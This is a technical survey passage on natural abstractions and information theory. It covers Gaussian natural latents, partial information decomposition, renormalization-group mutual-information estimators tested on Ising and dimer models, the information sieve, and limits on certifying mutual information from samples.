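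Better thermometers don't remove this error. As ρ approaches 1, the error rises towards half a bit but shrinks relative to the information the readings share. It drops to zero when ρ equals 1 and the two readings are identical.

| Correlation | Shared information | Redundancy error per side, exact mediator | Smallest level for both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits |
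| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.999 | 4.48 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits |

At a correlation of 0.5, a latent that explains everything has a redundancy error larger than the shared information, so it barely qualifies as a shared concept. At a correlation of 0.999, the error is about a ninth of the shared information.

The last column comes from allowing some mediation error. Wyner himself proposed this relaxation, and Sula and Gastpar solved it for Gaussian variables. If the latent leaves a correlation of α between X and Y unexplained, the smallest redundancy error per side is

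½ log₂ (1 + ρ)/(1 + α).

Letting the latent leave a little of the shared information unexplained can greatly reduce the redundancy error. With ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, less than 6% is unexplained, and the redundancy error falls from 0.46 to 0.27 bits. The two kinds of error are equal when α = ρ/(1 + ρ). Both are then ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)], which approaches 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1. Sula and Gastpar proved that a Gaussian latent is always among the best, so no latent of any kind can get both errors below this level.

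All these figures use the looser redundancy test, since the exact temperature, like the exact bias of a coin, fails the strict one.

### Many correlations at once

Two distant parts of a system usually share more than one feature. If the parts are described by X and Y, two lists of Gaussian variables, canonical correlation analysis separates the shared features.

1. Replace the variables of X by weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and do the same for Y.
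2. Compute the table of correlations between the new variables of X and those of Y.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of this table, and rotate both lists to match it.

The first new variable of X correlates only with the first new variable of Y, the second only with the second, and so on. The singular values are the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … of these pairs. Because the variables are Gaussian, uncorrelated pairs are independent, so the information X and Y share is the sum of the information shared within each pair.

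The rescaling in the first step removes the dependence on measurement units that affected Wentworth's 2021 simulation. The method still uses only ordinary matrix operations.

Sula and Gastpar determined how much of each pair's correlation the latent should explain. They proved that, for a given total mediation error, the best latent lowers every correlation above a common level to that level and leaves the weaker ones unchanged.

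For example, let the three correlations be 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3. The pairs share 1.68, 0.74 and 0.07 bits, or 2.48 bits in total. Suppose the latent may leave 0.5 bits unexplained. An equal division would leave 0.17 bits unexplained in each pair, but the weakest pair shares only 0.07 bits. The latent therefore explains none of that pair's shared information, and the remaining 0.43 bits are split equally between the other two pairs. Each of those has 0.216 bits unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.51.

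| Correlation before | Shared information | Left unexplained | Correlation given the latent | Redundancy error per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.68 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.51 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.51 | 0.13 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.3 | 0 |

The latent consists of two numbers and has a redundancy error of 0.31 bits per side. A latent that fully explained all three correlations would have an error of 1.09 bits per side, so leaving a fifth of the shared information unexplained reduces the error by more than two thirds.

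Equal shares of the tolerance are best because of diminishing returns. The more of a pair's information the latent already leaves unexplained, the less it saves by leaving out a little more, and the saving follows the same curve for every pair. Moving tolerance from a pair that has more to one that has less therefore increases the total saving, until their shares are equal or the weaker pair has nothing left to explain.

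As the permitted mediation error rises, the latent loses its features one at a time. In this example, it has three features when the permitted error is below 0.20 bits, two between 0.20 and 1.54, one between 1.54 and 2.48, and none above that. The introduction to the LessWrong series predicts from this that a concept shared by observers who are further and further apart should also lose its features one at a time instead of gradually blurring, because correlations weaken with distance.

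If all three correlations fall by 10% with each step of distance and the tolerance stays at 0.5 bits, the best latent has two features up to the third step, one at the fourth and none from the fifth onward. These drops depend on a fixed, nonzero tolerance. If the tolerance were zero, the latent would keep all three features at any distance. The size of the latent still depends on a chosen threshold, as in 2021, but the threshold is now an amount of information.

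### What the posts prove and what they announce

The posts prove the identity for the redundancy errors and argue that two imperfectly correlated Gaussian variables have no exact natural latent. They derive the trade-off curve for a single pair by combining the identity with Sula and Gastpar's theorem. A random search over valid latents found none that beat the curve. The posts state that exact natural latents also don't exist for more than two observables, but only sketch the extra step.

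In the posts, the author only announces the result about several correlations, gives a formula for the common level, and promises a proof later. The main part is nevertheless established, because Sula and Gastpar had already found the least information a latent can carry for a given mediation error, and by the identity, the latent that achieves this minimum also has the smallest total redundancy error. The prediction about distance has not been tested yet, although the author suggests looking for it in the representations that neural networks learn.

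The author also claimed that the trade-off curve settles the Gaussian case of the $500 problem, with the deterministic latent's error growing at most in proportion to the stochastic latent's. The author had not published a proof and did not claim the prize. Lorell's later proof covers only variables with finitely many values, so it doesn't cover the Gaussian case.

For Gaussian systems, a program can find the best approximate natural latent from a table of covariances, without guessing a candidate or summing over the states in between. Like the linear networks of 2021, the method does not extend to chaotic systems. The author concedes that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian and offers the Gaussian case as a simple model to learn from. The identity holds for every distribution, but using it to find the best latent requires Wyner's measure, which usually has no formula.

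### Dividing information about a target

K and C measure what variables have in common with each other. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, asked instead what several sources reveal about a separate target T. Their method, partial information decomposition, divides the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ have about T into four parts:

- redundant information R, which either source provides;
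- unique information U₁, which only X₁ provides;
- unique information U₂, which only X₂ provides;
- synergistic information S, which the sources provide only together.

If both sources are copies of T, all the information they carry about T is redundant. If the sources are two independent coins and T records whether they match, all the information is synergistic, because neither coin alone helps predict T.

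The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; T) = R + U₁

I(X₂; T) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

There are four unknowns, so someone has to define one of them. For each outcome of T, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about it. They define R as the average of these values over the outcomes. With this definition, no part is ever negative.

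But the definition compares only amounts of information, so it can count different information as redundant. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent coins and let T be the pair of results. Each coin provides 1 bit about every outcome, so R is 1 bit, even though the two bits describe different coins. Other researchers therefore added an *identity axiom*, which requires that the redundant information two sources have about their own joint state equal their mutual information. Two independent coins have zero mutual information, so under this axiom their redundant information is also zero.

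*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that the identity axiom, Williams and Beer's axioms, and the requirement that no part be negative cannot all hold. Three bits are enough to produce the conflict. Two are independent coin tosses, the third indicates whether they differ, and T consists of all three. Any two of the bits are independent, so no two single sources share any information. But each bit can be determined either from its own source or from the other two sources together, and the decomposition counts this as 1 bit of shared information for each of the three, or 3 bits in total. T contains only 2 bits of information, because any two of its bits determine the third, so some other part would have to be negative. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the same example to show that the parts can add up to more than the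 whole.

Changing the rule for adding the parts doesn't help either. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems with the same parts but different total information, so no formula can recover the total from the parts. With only two sources, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that three properties, each extending a standard principle of information theory, cannot all hold together, although any two can. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that a redundancy measure based on either Gács and Körner's measure or Wyner's cannot guarantee that all the parts are non-negative.

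The number of parts would be a problem even without these conflicts. Each part corresponds to a collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. There are 4 such collections for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. A decomposition over 20 patches of wood is therefore infeasible.

Wentworth was interested in a related problem, the information that many variables redundantly share about a target. *Natural Abstractions* reports his view that partial information decomposition is not useful for this problem because it deals with small systems. He did not expect any definition of redundancy to have the properties he wanted in a small system, so he looked for one that works in the limit of many variables.

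The results about three bits support the first half of that view, but size alone doesn't remove the conflict. If a thousand people record each of the three bits and we treat all the records of a given bit as one source, the system is large but the parts still don't add up. Natural latents avoid the problem because they pick out only the information every observable holds and leave the rest undivided.

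## Estimating far-away information from samples (2018 to 2026)

A program that looks for a natural latent generally needs the system's probability distribution, which is too large to handle outside special cases such as Gaussian variables. A researcher can instead collect samples of the system, such as snapshots from a simulation, and train a neural network to turn one region into a small summary that shares as much mutual information as possible with a distant region. Because this method needs only samples, the system does not have to be linear, and chaos alone does not rule the method out.

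The closest match to Wentworth's first definition comes from statistical physics and is older than the definition.

### A block, a buffer and an environment

Physicists who study large-scale behaviour use the *renormalization group*, a family of methods that repeatedly replace a detailed description with a coarser one. At each step, someone has to decide which features of each small block to keep. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed letting mutual information decide. They divide a lattice into a block V, an environment E, and a buffer of sites between them, which they ignore. A few two-valued variables H describe the block, and training looks for the rule P[H | V] that maximizes

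I(H; E).

The buffer corresponds to "far" in Wentworth's definition. Without it, H would also capture correlations between the block and its neighboring sites.

H depends on the environment only through V, so I(H; E) cannot exceed I(V; E). The two are equal exactly when H keeps all the information in the block about the environment. If H has enough variables, the best rules are therefore the valid summaries in Wentworth's sense. But the objective doesn't favour the smallest one. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave a block of four sites four hidden variables, each variable copied one site. If H has too few variables, the best rule keeps only as much information about the environment as H can hold.

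An exact solution is practical only for the smallest systems, so Koch-Janusz and Ringel approximated it with three small networks. One learned the joint probabilities of the block and environment, another learned the probabilities of the block alone, and the third computed H from V. Each training step used the first two networks to estimate a stand-in for I(H; E), then adjusted the third network's weights to increase it.

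Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested the method on the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. Below a critical temperature, most spins point the same way, and above it there is no overall direction. For a block of 2 by 2 spins and a single hidden variable H, the trained network gave all four spins equal weight, so H recorded the direction of the majority. This is the rule that the physicist Leo Kadanoff introduced in 1966. They then applied the method repeatedly to a grid of 128 by 128 spins and located the critical temperature to within 1%. They estimated the exponent that describes how correlations spread near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

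In the dimer model, links cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one link. A mathematical mapping shows that at large scales the model behaves like an electric field, which looks nothing like the individual links. With two hidden variables for an 8 by 8 block, the network's weights represented the vertical field and the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields, although nobody had given it the mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that depended strongly on each other but on nothing else. The network correctly gave these pairs almost no weight, because a strong correlation within a pair gives no information about the distant environment.

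### The feature that fades most slowly

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, worked out what the best summary contains when the buffer is wide. They used the *information bottleneck*, an older objective that also charges for the size of the summary. It minimizes

I(V; H) − β I(H; E),

so a bit of information about the environment is worth β bits of storage. For a very large β and an H with enough room, the solution is Wentworth's smallest summary. The objective of Koch-Janusz and Ringel is the limit of large β with the size of H fixed in advance.

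Gordon and colleagues' proof covers systems with short-range interactions on a long cylinder, where successive slices form a chain. Features of a slice fade at different rates along the chain. They prove that with a wide buffer, the best summary depends on the block only through the feature that fades most slowly. Physicists already call such features *relevant* because they determine large-scale behaviour.

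The result also gives the value of β below which the best summary is empty. If 12% of the slowest feature's strength survives the buffer, that value is about 1/0.12², or 69. As β increases further, H gains features one at a time, much as features of the Gaussian latents appear and disappear at thresholds. In a numerical check on the Ising model at its critical temperature, using a cylinder only three sites around, the computed summary agreed closely with the prediction.

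The theorem explains why training on such systems should find a physically meaningful quantity rather than an artifact of the network. But its weakness, like the Telephone Theorem's, is that it describes a limit in which little information may be left. In the example, a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to only about 0.01 bits.

### Estimating information by matching pairs

The original training method was slow and worked only for small problems. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, replaced it with an estimator that works like a matching game. From K snapshots, a program takes K summaries h₁, …, h_K and the K environments e₁, …, e_K that belong with them. A neural network f gives every possible pair a score, and the estimate is the average over i of

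log [ exp f(hᵢ, eᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(hⱼ, eᵢ) ) ].

The expression compares the probability that the network assigns to the true partner of eᵢ with 1/K, the probability from guessing. For example, suppose H is one bit that the environment fully determines, and K is 100. About 50 of the 100 summaries have the right value, so the network can at best give each of them a probability of 1/50. That is twice the probability from guessing, so the expression gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

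On average, the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, and it gets closer as f improves. A program can therefore train the scoring network and the network that computes H together, adjusting both to raise the estimate. Gökmen and colleagues report that this is three to four orders of magnitude faster than the 2017 method. A typical run took about 30 seconds, and they tested grids of up to 256 by 256 sites.

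The same four physicists gave the results for the Ising model in *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021). Below the critical temperature, a block shared exactly 1 bit with its environment, whatever the width of the buffer. That bit is the direction in which most spins point. Well above the critical temperature, the shared information fell exponentially with the buffer's width and was numerically zero once the buffer was two sites wide. At the critical temperature, it fell as a power of the width, by about 6% each time the width doubled.

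These three cases illustrate the Telephone Theorem. In the ordered magnet, one bit survives at any distance. At the critical temperature, if the power law continues, the information fades very slowly but is still lost in the theorem's sense.

The bit in the ordered magnet is also redundant information, because almost any large patch of spins reveals it. Redrawing the spins one at a time, as Wentworth proposed, leaves a large magnet's direction unchanged for an extremely long time. Koch-Janusz and Ringel had avoided this problem by generating their Ising samples with a method that flips whole clusters of spins at once.

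Gökmen and colleagues also studied dimers with an interaction that favors parallel alignment. At low temperatures, these dimers settle into one of four regular patterns, and the estimated information was 2 bits, enough to identify the pattern. Above the transition, the information fell as a power of the buffer's width. They also used the trained networks to calculate the exponent with which one feature's correlations fall with distance at high temperature, and obtained 1.00037, compared with a theoretical value of 1.

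These tests are convincing because physicists already knew the answers. They support abstractability for some lattice models, where one or two bits summarize a block's influence on its surroundings. They provide little evidence about chairs or gears, and none about whether people or AI systems use the same summaries.

### Looking for information that many variables share

Other methods look for redundant information without singling out a distant region. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *The Information Sieve*, search for a variable Y that maximizes

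Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) − I(X; Y),

where the Xᵢ are the observed variables and X is all of them together. If Y is one bit that k of the variables each contain in full, the sum is k and the subtraction is 1, so Y scores k − 1. A bit that only one variable contains scores nothing.

With two observed variables, the score equals their mutual information minus the mutual information that remains once Y is known. For a Y of fixed size, maximizing the score is therefore the same as minimizing Wentworth and Lorell's mediation error. The sieve does not test for redundancy, so it can return a bit that appears in only two variables out of hundreds. This suits it to data in which different groups of variables share different information, but its output need not be a natural latent.

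The computation is fast because the best Y depends on X only through a product of one factor for each variable. A program starts by giving every sample a random value of Y. It estimates how each variable's probabilities change with Y, uses those estimates to reassign the values of Y, and repeats both steps until the values settle. It then removes from each variable the information that Y explains and searches what is left for another Y. For images with 784 black or white pixels, the joint distribution has about 10²³⁶ entries, but one pass over 50,000 images with a two-valued Y takes about 80 million basic steps.

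Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran the sieve on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. It found 12 two-valued factors, which accounted for at least 40 bits of dependence among the pixels. Twelve bits can account for 40 because the score counts a bit again for each extra pixel that contains it. In another test, they estimated the factors from the top half of a digit and used them to fill in the bottom half. This roughly tests redundancy, since it can work only if the top half largely determines the factors.

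They also measured how well one layer of the sieve compresses digits with scrambled pixels. These are the average sizes, excluding the space needed to store the 100 reference patterns.

| Method | Bits per digit |
|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 328 |
| Each pixel separately | 297 |
| Nearest of 100 randomly chosen digits, plus corrections | 267 |
| One sieve variable with 100 values, plus corrections | 243 |

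The sieve does best here, though Ver Steeg and Galstyan note that it does not match the best compression methods. Each layer can also increase the number of values a variable takes, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate from limited data.

A version for continuous variables avoids that growth. *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues, 2016) assumes that Y is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. In standardized units, a variable whose correlation with Y is ρ gets a weight proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ²), so a variable with a correlation of 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.5. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The paper reports that the method separated mixed Gaussian signals that a standard technique cannot separate, and recovered structure in brain scans.

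*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) presents a method for estimating Gács and Körner's measure, which counts only the information that each of two inputs determines exactly. The sieve leaves out this requirement. The method adapts the *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses data into latent variables and the other reconstructs the data from them.

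Noise usually reduces that measure to zero, so a method for real data, such as two photographs of the same object, must allow approximate agreement. The paper studies *usable information*, an approximation based on what a network can extract. By this measure, an encrypted copy contains little information, but the amount depends on the network as well as the data.

### How much information samples can certify

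An estimate of mutual information is more useful if it comes with a guarantee that the true value is at least as high. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all such guarantees. Take any method that computes a number from N samples and, whatever the distribution, has at least a 99% chance of returning a number no higher than the true mutual information. For N of 50 or more, there is at least a 96% chance that the number is no higher than

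2 ln N + 5

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

Certifying 50 bits (34.7 nats) requires ln N to be at least 14.8, or about 2.8 million samples. Certifying 500 bits requires about 10⁷⁴ samples. The matching game has a lower ceiling, because even a perfect score on a batch of K samples is only K times better than guessing. Its estimate is therefore at most log₂ K bits, so 50 bits would require a batch of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, samples.

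The limit exists because the size of a large collection can be estimated from samples only through repeats. Suppose each sample is a pair of identical files, picked at random from an unknown collection. The mutual information between the two files is then the logarithm of the number of files in the collection. Repeats become likely once the number of samples, N, is about the square root of the number of files. A researcher who sees no repeats can conclude that the collection has at least roughly N² files, which puts the mutual information at 2 log₂ N bits or more, but cannot tell whether the collection is vastly larger.

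An earlier paper on neural estimators had claimed that far fewer samples were enough. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality. They proposed estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies. In their experiments, this gave more realistic values when the mutual information was large, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true value.

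Assumptions about the distribution can remove the limit. Suppose X and Y consist of 50 independent pairs of Gaussian variables, each with a correlation of 0.866, so each pair shares 1 bit. Someone who knows this structure but not the correlations can estimate the 50-bit total to within about 0.3 bits from 1,000 samples.

Small summaries are affected much less, even without such assumptions. A two-bit summary can share at most 2 bits with anything, which is well below the matching game's limit of 6.6 bits for a batch of 100. Ordinary sampling error remains, but more samples reduce it. Gökmen and colleagues also note that their small blocks avoid the range in which such estimators are unreliable.

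A summary may still leave information out even when we can certify what it keeps. Suppose V and E have 1,000 bits each, and a fixed table, filled in by coin flips, gives the value of E for every value of V. V and E then share almost 1,000 bits. But a million random samples will almost certainly never repeat a value of V, so each value of E looks like a new set of coin flips, and the data look exactly as if V and E were unrelated. Real materials are unlikely to behave like this, but that is a judgement about physics that samples alone cannot confirm. One way to check an estimator is to run it on artificial data with a known answer. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) covers data of this kind.

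### Whether the summary is the best, and the same everywhere

None of these methods guarantees that its summary is the best one. The sieve's updates improve the score at every step but may stop at a local optimum, so Ver Steeg and colleagues usually run the continuous version ten times and keep the best result. Gökmen and colleagues' estimate is a lower bound on what the best summary would achieve, so a low value may mean that little information exists or that training failed to capture it.

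The network may also be unable to compute the best summary. Gökmen and colleagues compute each variable of H from a weighted sum of the sites in the block. If the distant environment reveals only whether two fair coins in the block match, the best summary contains 1 bit. A variable that compares a weighted sum of the coins with a threshold can keep at most 0.31 bits, for instance by recording whether both are heads. A more flexible network would solve this case, but the researcher would have to know that one is needed.

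Separate training runs can also give different summaries. For the parallel dimers at low temperature, Gökmen and colleagues obtained several pairs of rules, but these differed only in how they labelled the same four patterns. At higher temperatures, the rules could mix several features, and the physicists had to compare many runs to separate them. The rules also depend on the width of the buffer. Near the Ising model's critical temperature, a narrow buffer gave rules that averaged the spins on the block's edge. With a wider buffer, the rules just below the critical temperature weighted all the spins equally, while those just above it became random because there was little information left to find. If the buffer is too wide, sampling noise hides the remaining signal.

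A chain of spins shows why one summary may not serve every distant region. The spins to the left of a block depend on it only through its left end, and those to the right only through its right end. Wentworth's smallest summary for both sides is therefore the two end spins, which take two bits. Koch-Janusz and Ringel compared three one-bit summaries and found that copying one end keeps twice as much information as a vote between the two ends with ties broken at random. The vote halves the correlation with each side, and for weak correlations information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the vote keeps a quarter of the information about each side. A majority vote of the whole block keeps almost no information when the block is long.

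But a copy of the left end is nearly useless for predicting anything to the right of a long block, so a program trained on the left side would return a different bit from one trained on the right. In the ordered two-dimensional magnet, the same bit helps predict distant regions in every direction, but a researcher can learn this from samples only by training on several distant regions and comparing the summaries.
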